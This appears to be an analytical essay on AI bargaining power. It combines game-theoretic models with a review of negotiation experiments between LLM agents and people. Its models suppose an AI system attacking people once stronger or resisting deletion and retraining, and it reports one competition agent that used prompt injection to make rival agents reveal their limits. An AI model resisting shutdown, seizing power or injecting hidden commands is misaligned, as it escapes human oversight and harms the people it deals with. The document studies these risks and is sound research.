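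An AI system might make up for these weaknesses by reasoning in much more depth. Game theorists measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest machine that can carry it out. The machine's current state determines its next move, and the other side's reply determines which state comes next. In a game where each side chooses between two moves, copying the other side's last move takes only two states.

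In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) matched a player restricted to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, against a player with unlimited powers of reasoning. They considered only automata that can always return to their earlier behaviour, so the unlimited player can experiment without triggering a permanent punishment. They showed that the unlimited player has a strategy that is best whichever of these automata it faces. In some games, the restricted player can exploit this to "blackmail" the unlimited one.

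In the game of insisting and yielding, for example, the simpler player could choose a machine that always insists. The clever player would work this out and yield, because that gets him 1 instead of 0. An opponent who couldn't spot the pattern might have kept insisting. But this strategy fails in zero-sum games, where one side wins exactly what the other loses. Gilboa and Samet show that in those games the clever player can hold the simpler one to the payoff he could have guaranteed himself.

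No real system has unlimited reasoning power, so the size of the gap between the two sides matters. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that in a repeated zero-sum game, a larger machine gains a lasting advantage only if it is exponentially larger. If one player has k states and the other has k² or k¹⁰, the average payoff still approaches the value of a single round between equally able players as k grows.

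In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the predictor wins if the coins match. A player with 20 states can choose a random sequence of 20 heads and tails and repeat it forever. To exploit this, the predictor has to remember the sequence. It needs a different state for each sequence it might have to remember, and there are 2²⁰ of them, so it needs about a million states. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, proved that when the opponent has k states and k is large, the threshold for almost perfect prediction is close to 2^k states, though a slightly smaller machine does nearly as well.

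A computer needs only 20 bits of memory to have about a million states. But if the person also has 20 bits, she has a million states too, and by the same rule a computer would need about a million bits, or roughly 130 kilobytes, to predict her. If she could keep track of 40 bits, it would need about 137 gigabytes, and if she could keep track of 100, it would need more memory than anyone could build.

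People don't play this well, though. In the theorems, the simpler player can choose her machine at random, but people are bad at choosing randomly. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, researchers at Bell Labs, built small machines that beat people at this kind of guessing by looking for patterns in their choices. Ben-Porath's theorem is therefore better evidence of what a careful simple strategy could achieve than of how people would do without help. Someone who let a computer pick her moves at random would be much harder to predict.

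The predictor also needs time. Neyman and Spencer mention a conjecture that even a player with unlimited memory gains almost nothing if the game has far fewer than k log k rounds, where k is the number of states. For 20 states, this is about 86 rounds using base-2 logarithms, although the conjecture concerns very large k. A trading program could play that many rounds in a second, while two governments might not exchange 86 offers in a decade.

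Prediction has a different effect in bargaining, which is rarely zero-sum. In a long relationship, many divisions of the gains can last, provided each side gets at least the minimum it could secure if the other tried to punish it. Neyman and Spencer's results imply that a side with enough computing power to use a far more complex strategy can punish more effectively, which can lower the other side's minimum. This doesn't force the simpler side to accept only that minimum, and it can't affect what that side would get by leaving the relationship.

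### Whether AI systems would yield

Whether these models apply to AI depends on what adapting quickly means. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003), an announcement of Bergstrom and Lachmann's work, concludes that "learning more quickly is not always beneficial for a species." In their model, a faster population switches sooner to whichever habit works better at the moment, but nobody becomes more skilled. An AI system can gain skill quickly without changing its demands every time someone refuses an offer.

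The system could also look ahead. Suppose the other side insists now but would start to yield after n rounds of resistance. Over T rounds, yielding from the start earns 1 per round, or T in total. Holding out earns nothing for n rounds and 2 in each round after that, or 2(T − n), which is more than T if n is less than T/2. A system that could predict n would know when holding out was worthwhile. But if the other side would never give in, yielding would still be the best reply, even with foresight.

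A capable system could commit itself as well, and its learning would help it choose what to commit to. Suppose the seller of the machine knows only that the buyer's limit is somewhere between 60 and 100, with every value equally likely. If she commits to a price p in this range, she makes a sale with probability (100 − p)/40. As her own fallback is 40, her average gain is

(p − 40)(100 − p)/40.

Her average gain is highest at p = 70, where she gains 22.5 but loses one sale in four. If she and each buyer had split the surplus equally, she would have gained 20 without losing any sales, so commitment alone adds only 2.5. If she could learn each buyer's limit first and then commit to a price just below it, she would gain almost 40. A fast learner that stops adapting once it has found the buyer's limit would therefore be a much tougher opponent than a slow one.

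Software may also be able to commit more credibly than people. A company could publish its negotiating program's code and let outsiders check that the same code runs on its servers, whereas nobody can inspect a human negotiator's mind that way. The company would also have more to lose by giving in. If one of its 10,000 copies accepted a low offer, word would spread and customers would try the same offer on the rest. Supermarkets already benefit from this kind of firmness by posting prices that cashiers can't change.

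A company that commits to a price by publishing a program can replace that program the next morning, so a buyer with time to spare might wait. The commitment is convincing only if someone else controls the updates or a court can punish the company for changing the program. The buyer also has to notice the commitment, however quickly the company makes it. If he hasn't read the message announcing the program's final price, he may still make a commitment of his own, and then neither side can accept the other's terms.

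Full authority to sign a deal makes it harder for an AI system to commit to a position, because the other side knows the system is also free to concede. Schelling observed that a negotiator can gain from having instructions she can't change, because the other side knows it is pointless to press her for more. An AI system may likewise do better by giving up part of its authority, for example by letting its owner set a minimum price that it can't lower.

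People have strong commitments of their own, often because their institutions are slow. A minister can tell a foreign negotiator that parliament won't ratify a treaty without a certain clause. A minimum wage stops employers from bargaining below it, however persuasive their software is. AI agents could adjust to a new minimum wage within hours, but an employer who wanted to change it would have to win over a legislature. Governments could use such laws to protect people who bargain against much more skilful software, although fixed terms would also prevent some deals that both sides would have accepted.

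## The view that fast-growing skill makes agreements hard to keep

Laws and contracts with fixed terms protect people only while both sides keep to them. On the fifth view, fast learning is dangerous mainly because it gives the side growing stronger a reason to reopen the terms, and the other side a reason to act first. To judge this view, it helps to know how time affects a negotiation when neither side is changing.

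### Patience and the pace of offers

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and each refusal delays the deal by one round. Let d₁ be the value the first proposer puts on a gain one round from now, as a fraction of the same gain today, and let d₂ be the same for the other party. A party with a d of 0.9 values 10 next round the same as 9 now.

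Let x be the share the first party gets whenever it proposes, and y the share the second party gets whenever it proposes. The first party has to offer only what the second would get by refusing, which is d₂y, so x = 1 − d₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d₁x. Together these give

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

In the sale of the machine, where the surplus is 40, suppose the seller makes the first offer and has a d of 0.9, while the buyer's is 0.8. She gets 0.2/0.28, or 71 per cent of the surplus, and the price is about 68.60. If they swap values, she gets 0.1/0.28, or 36 per cent, and the price is about 54.30. Nobody waits in either case. Powell (2006) notes in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the model has a single equilibrium, in which the other party accepts the first offer.

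The pace of offers matters much less than patience. Suppose that the rounds above last a day and that the parties shorten them. If each side's value of waiting falls at a constant rate r per day, then d = e^(−rt) for a round of t days, and as t approaches zero the first party's share approaches

r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

The seller's rate is about 0.105 and the buyer's about 0.223, so she gets 68 per cent whoever makes the first offer. With day-long rounds, she got 71 per cent by going first and would have got 64 per cent if the buyer had. Exchanging offers every second instead of every day therefore only removes the small advantage of going first.

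This result assumes that both sides speed up together. If only one side is fast, the outcome depends on which step slows the other down. Suppose a program replies instantly while a ministry needs a week to draft each counter-offer. The program can refuse and make a new offer at once, but every refusal by the ministry delays the talks by a week, and in the model the program takes the whole surplus. Now suppose the ministry needs the week to read each offer but can attach a counter-offer to its reply. The program must then wait a week after each refusal, and the ministry takes the whole surplus. Real negotiations mix the two cases and rarely end so lopsidedly. Still, a slow party has good reason to prepare its counter-offers in advance, which an AI adviser could help it do.

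Thinking speed doesn't make a party more or less patient. A program may do a year's worth of reasoning in an hour, but interest on an unpaid bill still builds up by the calendar. A company can wait for any one deal if it has thousands of others under way, but not if its model will be obsolete in six months.

### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Rubinstein's parties stay equally strong from round to round, but a fast learner may be much stronger by next year. Political scientists have studied such shifts in strength between countries. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight, which raises the question of why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach it.

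One explanation for why states fight instead of settling is that they hide their strength from each other. Another is that they can't commit themselves to keeping a settlement, whereas the previous view treated commitment as a tactic. Some scholars add a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, but Powell argues that this is also a commitment problem. Two states could hold a lottery for an indivisible territory, weighted by their chances of winning a war, if each trusted the other to accept the result.

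Suppose people and an AI system divide one unit of income each year, and each side values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's. The whole stream is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Either side can start a conflict. The winner takes the whole stream, and the conflict costs each side 1. If the AI's chance of winning is 0.5 this year, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side. Together they would get 8 from fighting, which is 2 less than they would get from peace.

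Now suppose everyone expects the AI's chance of winning to rise to 0.9 next year and stay there. Fighting next year would be worth 8 to the AI and 0 to people. Assume also that the stronger side takes the whole gain from peace next year, so people get only the 0 they could get by fighting. The AI can give people at most the full unit this year, so waiting is worth at most 1 to them, while fighting now is worth 4. The AI would be willing to promise them more from next year on, but both sides know it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

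If the AI's chance of winning rises only to 0.55 by next year, people could get 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 by fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, slightly more than fighting now, so peace can hold.

The assumption about who takes next year's gain matters when the rise is medium-sized. The table compares it with the opposite assumption, that people keep the whole gain. Fighting now is worth 4 in every case.

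| AI's chance of winning next year | Waiting is worth, if the AI takes the gain | Waiting is worth, if people keep the gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.15 | 5.95 | Peace can hold |
| 0.65 | 3.25 | 5.05 | Depends on who takes the gain |
| 0.75 | 2.35 | 4.15 | Depends on who takes the gain |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.80 | Peace fails |

Above about 0.77, no division of next year's gain can keep the peace. This limit follows from a general condition Powell derives, that peace fails when the rising side's discounted value of fighting next year exceeds its value of fighting now by more than the total that peace would save. With a rise to 0.9, the difference is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, and peace saves only 2.

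Powell applies the condition beyond war, to any setting in which two sides can't commit to how they will divide benefits in the future and either can use some wasteful form of power to lock in a share before the balance changes. His examples include coups, civil wars and parties that entrench a policy in the bureaucracy to protect it from the next government. Between people and an AI system with legal rights, that step might be a ban, the seizure of its servers or the cancellation of every contract with it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies this reasoning to rival countries and argues that there is a significant risk that one would attack before another could develop superintelligence.

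A one-off sale, like the sale of the machine, avoids the problem because the seller's skill next year can't change a price the buyer has already paid. Extra skill at haggling also doesn't matter much if it doesn't change either side's fallback. The danger is in long relationships where one side's fallback is improving quickly and the terms can be renegotiated.

The historical evidence is mixed. Some historians think German leaders accepted war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to be stronger a few years later. But the United States overtook Britain around the same time without a war between them. The model fits both cases because it predicts conflict only when the shift in power is large and fast compared with the benefits of peace. This condition also makes the model hard to test, because nobody can measure a country's chance of winning a war that never happened.

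### The case for giving AI systems contract and property rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein propose a legal solution. They consider AI systems of roughly human-level ability that plan strategically and have goals people don't share. Under current law, such a system is property. Its owner can delete or retrain it, and would want to, because a replacement with more suitable goals would be more profitable. A system that foresees this has reason to resist, which gives people who foresee the resistance reason to act first.

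In their model, people are one player and AI systems are another. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking. So both attack, even though both would have done better in peace.

Threatening an AI system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. With the figures above, the law could make people give up 1,500 of the 5,000 to an AI system that works for them peacefully. The system would then prefer 1,500 to the 1,000 it gets in a conflict, and people would prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. If attacking an unresisting opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer would satisfy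 both sides. People would also have reason to withdraw the right later, because anything the AI system gains comes out of their share.

Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, much as companies can. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer and seller may not trade at all, because each would do best by taking what the other provides and giving nothing in return. A court removes that temptation by making the cheat pay damages. No court could enforce a contract in which people and AI systems only promised not to attack each other, since a successful attacker would leave nobody to sue it. But courts can enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine design, and the two sides can make such exchanges indefinitely.

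In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. The combined game then has these payoffs, with people's listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trading is now the best reply to trading, but attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and see the law as a way for each side to show that it intends to trade. How much trust the two sides need depends on the value of the trade. If trade is worth V to each, a side does better by trading when the chance that the other will trade is at least

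1,000/(V − 4,000).

If the value of trade, V, is 6,000, the chance that the other side will keep the agreement has to be at least one half. If V is 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. If V is barely more than 5,000, each side has to be almost certain that the other will keep the agreement.

The rights they propose would give AI systems less than comparable authority. They would deny AI systems the right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their workings private, because each could suddenly change the balance of power or hide a change from people. They make no strong prediction about political rights, and note that foreign companies make enforceable contracts in countries where they can't vote.

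### How much trade can achieve

The figure of 1,667 exchanges is calculated without discounting later gains. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number of exchanges needed, but this is true only for patient players. If a gain one exchange later is worth d times as much, an endless series of exchanges is worth 3/(1 − d). This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994, and below that no number of exchanges is enough. At 100 exchanges a year, each side has to value next year's gains at about 94 per cent of this year's or more. At 1,000 a year, about 55 per cent is enough. Fast software could therefore help to keep the peace by allowing more trade, provided the thousandth deal of the year is worth as much as the first.

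A more serious difficulty is that the payoffs stay fixed while the two sides trade. Salib and Goldstein discuss the danger of rising power when they criticise the right not to be deleted, and argue that trade avoids it because both sides gain. But both sides also gain from peace in Powell's model, and peace can still fail. Trade lets the two sides tolerate a larger shift in power, but some shifts would still be too large.

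The earlier example shows how much trade it would take to prevent conflict. Suppose that trade adds a fraction g to the unit of income each year, that conflict would end the trade, and that the AI's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to 0.9. If people keep all of next year's gains from peace, waiting is worth 2.8 + 10g to them, so trade has to add at least 12 per cent to income. If the two sides divide those gains equally, it has to add about 38 per cent. If the AI takes them all, waiting is worth only 1 + g, and trade has to quadruple income. The proposal's success therefore depends heavily on how well people can still bargain once they are weaker.

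People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they would have it because of comparative advantage, the principle that a party gains by buying something when producing it would mean giving up more than the payment. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300 than to give up $500 of work. Similarly, an AI system that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, however good it was at maintenance, to save computing time for something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein accept that the argument fails if the system is short of energy, because people need energy to live and a powerful enough system might prefer to take it from them. Even where trade continues, comparative advantage shows only that people could earn something, which may be less than an attacker could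 seize.

Under the proposal, an AI system could also become dangerous by spending its earnings on weapons or computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference for systems that people can easily control or that could already defeat humanity with almost no losses. For systems in between, they think conflict is practically certain without rights, so granting rights could at worst delay it. They concede that the delay could be harmful if the system used the time to become unbeatable.

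This reply relies on the assumption that conflict is the default. Under the payoffs it uses, attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, and its proponents acknowledge that other payoffs would produce a different game. If people could keep such systems under control for another decade without granting rights, a delay gained by granting rights would be worth much less.

They also cite evidence that trade makes peace more likely among people. In India, cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany were major trading partners before they went to war in 1914. None of these cases involves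 a partner whose abilities could multiply within a few years, so they are better evidence that trade has benefits than that it can survive a large shift in power.

### Making agreements last

Outside enforcement is the most direct remedy. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and it promises people enough, starting next year, to make waiting worth 4 to them. The promise has to be worth 3.33 next year, because 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4. Keeping it would leave the AI with 6.67, but the AI could get 8 by fighting. An enforcer would have to impose a further penalty of at least 1.33 for breaking the promise, which is more than the whole income for one year.

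Courts do this routinely in commerce. A landlord whose neighbourhood becomes fashionable can't raise the rent during a fixed lease. Coalition parties usually have no such court, so a party that is rising in the polls can threaten to bring down the government unless its partners renegotiate. Powell compares the problem with arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't ignore the ruling. Whoever enforces agreements with an AI system therefore has to remain stronger than the system, including in any dispute over who controls the enforcer.

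Verification is of limited help because more information can make conflict more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, when British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. They grew readier to fight as they became confident that nothing they were willing to concede would be enough. Similarly, an honest report that an AI system will be far stronger next year could prompt people to act before then.

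Verification is more useful for enforcing limits on growth itself. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems could have to report what they use computing power for and give regulators copies of their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They would set penalties according to how far a breach helped the system escape control, since secret self-improvement may harm nobody at first. Such monitoring must cost less than peace saves. In the worked example, peace saves 2 in total, so monitoring that cost 0.2 a year forever would use up the entire saving. President Eisenhower raised a similar concern in 1953, writing that the burden of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

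An AI system could also pay in advance. People would accept the rise to 0.9 if they received 3 now on top of this year's unit, because they would then have the 4 that fighting is worth to them. But the system would have to own that much already. If it tried to borrow against its future strength, the lender would doubt its promise to repay, just as people doubted the original promise. The payment would also have to be something the AI couldn't take back later.

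Both sides can also transfer control in stages. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that adds to military strength, so each concession can lead to another demand. The states still never fight if small concessions change their strength only slightly, because the rising state asks for a little each time and always leaves the other just willing to accept. Conflict becomes possible when one small concession, such as control of a mountain pass, might bring a jump in strength. Powell calculates that if fighting would destroy a fraction c of the benefits, a jump is sure to cause a war only if it raises the chance of winning by at least c/(1 − c). If c is a fifth, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

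Albania's step-by-step transfer of tender decisions to Diella could bring a similar jump when the last officials who can run a tender leave.

Slower growth in capability works the same way. In the example, people will wait for a rise of up to about 6.7 percentage points from an even chance, even if the AI takes all of next year's gain. Monthly negotiations wouldn't raise this limit, because the AI has only a month's income to hand over each month. Whether people wait depends on how fast the AI's strength grows compared with what it can pay them to accept that growth.

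Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.9 over eight years, by 5 points a year. Peace holds throughout. To keep people from fighting, the AI has to leave them 85 per cent of income in the first year, and their share falls by 5 points a year to 50 per cent in the eighth. After that, the AI's strength stops growing, it no longer has to pay for peace, and people get nothing. At the start, the payments together are worth exactly 4 to people, the same as fighting immediately.

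Slow growth on its own therefore prevents the conflict but leaves people just as weak at the end. It also gives them eight years of high income, which they could spend on becoming stronger. Salib and Goldstein recommend investing in defences, so that an AI would still lose a lot by attacking people, and in skills that AI systems would still pay for. If people's strength grew as fast as the AI's, the AI's chance of winning would stay at 0.5, and it would never have a reason to renegotiate.

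## What negotiation experiments with AI agents have found

The arguments so far rest mostly on theory and analogy. Since 2025, researchers have also run more than 100,000 negotiations between AI agents and far fewer between agents and people. In one experiment, the agents traded their users' real belongings.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents spend a week trading the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes how the company's model Claude first interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Each volunteer's answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers in the office's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting their users.

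Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers then met to swap the goods. The comparison between Opus and Haiku therefore rests on simulated deals, although the volunteers judged the results of all four markets before learning which was real.

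People represented by Opus closed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku (2.07, p = 0.001). Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05. The gap was much wider for a broken folding bike, which an Opus agent sold for $65 and a Haiku agent sold to the same buyer for $38. Items offered by Opus were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.057).

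The four markets produced 782 two-party deals, or nearly six per person in each market. At about $2.50 a deal, the better model was worth roughly $14 to someone with a budget of $100. The two extra deals may have been worth more, but other people may have lost deals as a result. The real market had no Haiku agents and closed 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199, so weaker agents don't seem to have reduced total trade, though the comparison is rough because one of those three markets was also all-Opus. If Opus agents were simply reaching the best offers first, their advantage would disappear once everyone had Opus. Anthropic warns that the price differences may be overstated, since Opus agents may have found better opportunities rather than haggled better.

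People with weaker agents hardly seemed to notice. In a survey after the market closed, the volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 volunteers who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

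Anthropic concludes that people disadvantaged by such a gap might not realise it. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because at least 20 of the 28 volunteers would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to distinguish their preference from chance. The fairness ratings are more convincing. Ordinary users would also have less information than these volunteers, because they would see only their own agent's deals, while the volunteers saw the results of all four markets. People can protect themselves from a bad agent by replacing it, but only if they know how much it is costing them. Of the volunteers Anthropic asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for an agent like theirs.

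Some volunteers told their agents to bargain hard, but this made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set much higher asking prices. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. However, the volunteers chose their own negotiating style, so the aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. Anthropic assigned the models at random, which makes its comparison of Opus and Haiku more reliable.

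Anthropic studied its own models and its own staff, who were volunteers trading small sums with colleagues. No humans bargained directly in any of the markets, so the experiment doesn't show whether Opus or Haiku would have got better prices than the volunteers could have got themselves.

### Stronger models, other companies' models and patience

Other experiments also found that stronger models get better terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself. OpenAI's o3 did best overall and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst.

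Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the researchers also compared six sizes of one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The largest had 64 times as many weights as the smallest. Larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers.

The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, changing the buyer's model changed the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, changing the seller's model changed it by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, by contrast, a better model was worth nearly as much to a buyer as to a seller. The seller's private knowledge of the wholesale cost may explain the difference, since a skilled seller could use it and a weak one could reveal it.

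The agents also made mistakes that few people would make with their own money. Some buyers agreed to prices above their budget or above the retail price, and some sellers agreed to prices below cost. Buyers with large budgets settled early and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared the effects of a stronger model and of patience. They ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The seller made a product for 30 a unit and the buyer resold it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low, and the two had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. Both agents' instructions stated how much of a deal's value each side would lose per round of delay.

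| What changed | Buyer's share of the surplus | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer was the patient side instead of the seller | 46.1% to 80.6% | About 35 points |
| The buyer had the stronger model (GPT-5.2) and the seller the weaker (GPT-5-mini), instead of the reverse | 35.2% to 52.3% | About 17 points |
| Google's best model bought from Alibaba's, instead of the reverse | 61.2% to 79.0% | About 18 points |

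The patience figures come from matches between different companies' flagship models. Patience moved the split in the direction that Rubinstein's model predicts, but by less. The model predicts that the buyer's share would go from 13.1 to 91.4 per cent, but the agents' splits were closer to even at both extremes.

Liang and Xu also attribute 90 per cent of the explained variation in the split to patience and 8 per cent to model capability, though all the factors together explained only about 15 per cent of the total variation. These shares understate the importance of capability because they come from models bargaining against copies of themselves, so neither side could be more capable. The matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini are a fairer test, and patience still mattered more than twice as much as capability in those matches.

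But patience in this experiment was just a number in each agent's instructions, and each agent accepted the other's number as true. A company could tell its agent to act patiently however much delay cost, but a real opponent would have no reason to believe that the company could wait. A faster learner would gain real patience only by earning enough from other deals to afford to wait.

A more capable model also doesn't beat every less capable one. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3 per cent of the surplus when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's flagships. Changing which company's flagship was the buyer and which was the seller moved the split by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as the gap between GPT-5.2 and its smaller version. Liang and Xu don't know which part of the companies' training is responsible.

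Capability made a clearer difference to how well models avoided bad deals. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the weakest accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, despite instructions to reject them, while the flagships never did. In the 1,440 negotiations between different companies' flagships, this happened three times, always with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A fallback protects only a bargainer who can recognise when a deal is worse than walking away, so someone with a weak agent could end up worse off than if they had not negotiated.

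In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion, that better models don't negotiate better. However, they tested four small OpenAI models, each bargaining only against itself. If a model is skilled at both selling and buying, the price may end up where it would between two bad negotiators. Matches between different models, like those in the other experiments, are better evidence of which one would win.

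### Using information and leverage

The argument for pooling records assumed that a program could profit from knowing what each customer wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can do this. The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

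The agents understood the lists. Halfway through, about 70 per cent of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. But when only the seller had a list, the buyer's average result rose from 0.650 to 0.719 and the seller's fell from 0.446 to 0.402, on a scale from 0 (the point of walking away) to 1 (the ideal deal). With 100 negotiations per condition, the buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be due to chance. The safest reading is that the seller's knowledge helped the buyer but not the seller.

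Sellers tended to use the list to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. For example, when the two sides preferred different models of car, a seller who gave way on the model got almost the same price as one who didn't. The final price followed the first price named much more closely than how much either side cared about price.

The researchers then made the agents write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in exchange. The offers looked more strategic, but the deals were no more efficient, and informed agents failed to agree in 20 per cent of negotiations, up from 13 per cent. A company using these models might therefore gain little from having records of every offer a buyer had made. Part of the reason may be that developers train language models to be helpful, and a company could train a negotiator differently.

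The agents in Shah and colleagues' experiment also failed to use a strong position. They negotiated the sale of a house that the buyer valued at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000. Human pairs with the same figures typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. The researchers then varied each agent's fallback and how urgently it needed a deal. When its instructions included details of the house, OpenAI's o4-mini typically settled at $226,300 if the seller was in a strong position and at $235,000 if the seller was in a weak one, although a stronger seller should get a higher price. GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios.

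An agent that ignores its fallback can't use a better one to get a better price. But the models tested were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and a company could fix this fault with a few lines of ordinary code that calculate a minimum price from the fallback and stop the agent from going below it.

Good instructions can make a large difference even when every agent uses the same model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained over a chair, a lease and a job offer. An early version of the study covered about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu give the final total as 182,812. Agents with friendly instructions reached agreement more often but got less from each agreement, while agents with dominant instructions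 got more.

The agent that took the largest share used prompt injection: it hid commands in its messages that made opposing AI agents reveal what they were prepared to offer. This exploited a known weakness in the software, and there is no reason to expect it to work on a person. The agent also ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for the other agents' satisfaction, which kept it from winning the overall prize. The agent with the best combined results prepared thoroughly before each negotiation. It worked out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and kept this analysis hidden from the other side. It reached agreement 81 per cent of the time.

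These results seem to conflict with Project Deal, where instructions to be aggressive had no clear effect. But the volunteers there gave one interview of less than ten minutes, while the MIT competitors could test their instructions against other agents and had five days to revise them before the final round. "Bargain hard" may be too crude an instruction to help. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with a 2025 experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which the way people instructed their agents affected the results.

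### People with AI help and people against AI

There is far less evidence on people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people and software play the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour, value the colours differently, and take turns proposing swaps. In games with three colours, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of the highest possible surplus and groups of language models achieved up to 62 per cent.

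Programs written for the game did better, achieving 74 to 80 per cent across its versions. Each time another player accepted or refused an offer, these programs ruled out every set of values that didn't fit the decision. They learned about the other players during a game, but not from one game to the next. Their success suggests that quick learning can help bargainers find good trades. It doesn't show that the programs would take a larger share from people, because no group mixed people with software.

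In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied 243 people who played the same game with AI help. Each person played one game with an adviser that suggested proposals, one with a coach that commented on the person's own proposals, and one with a delegate that could act for them. All three used the same model, which had done better than people in earlier tests of the game. Of the participants, 44 per cent liked the adviser best and 19 per cent the delegate, but only the delegate significantly increased the group's total surplus.

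People using the adviser or coach often changed or ignored proposals that would have created more surplus. This weakens the idea that assisted humans can match AI agents by using the same models, since they would also have to recognise good advice. But the delegate proposed trades that were good for both sides, and players who weren't using it gained 21.6 per cent more surplus when someone else was. An owner who wanted a larger share could presumably instruct a delegate to be less generous.

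People may also treat an AI negotiator worse than a human one. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in groups of three. In each round, the players divided 12 points, and any two could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, but all the players were human.

In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 per cent less per round (£0.725 against £0.879). Other players left them out of slightly more agreements and gave them worse terms in those they joined, which accounted for most of the gap. The gap was about the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human. It did not clearly shrink over ten rounds with the same partners.

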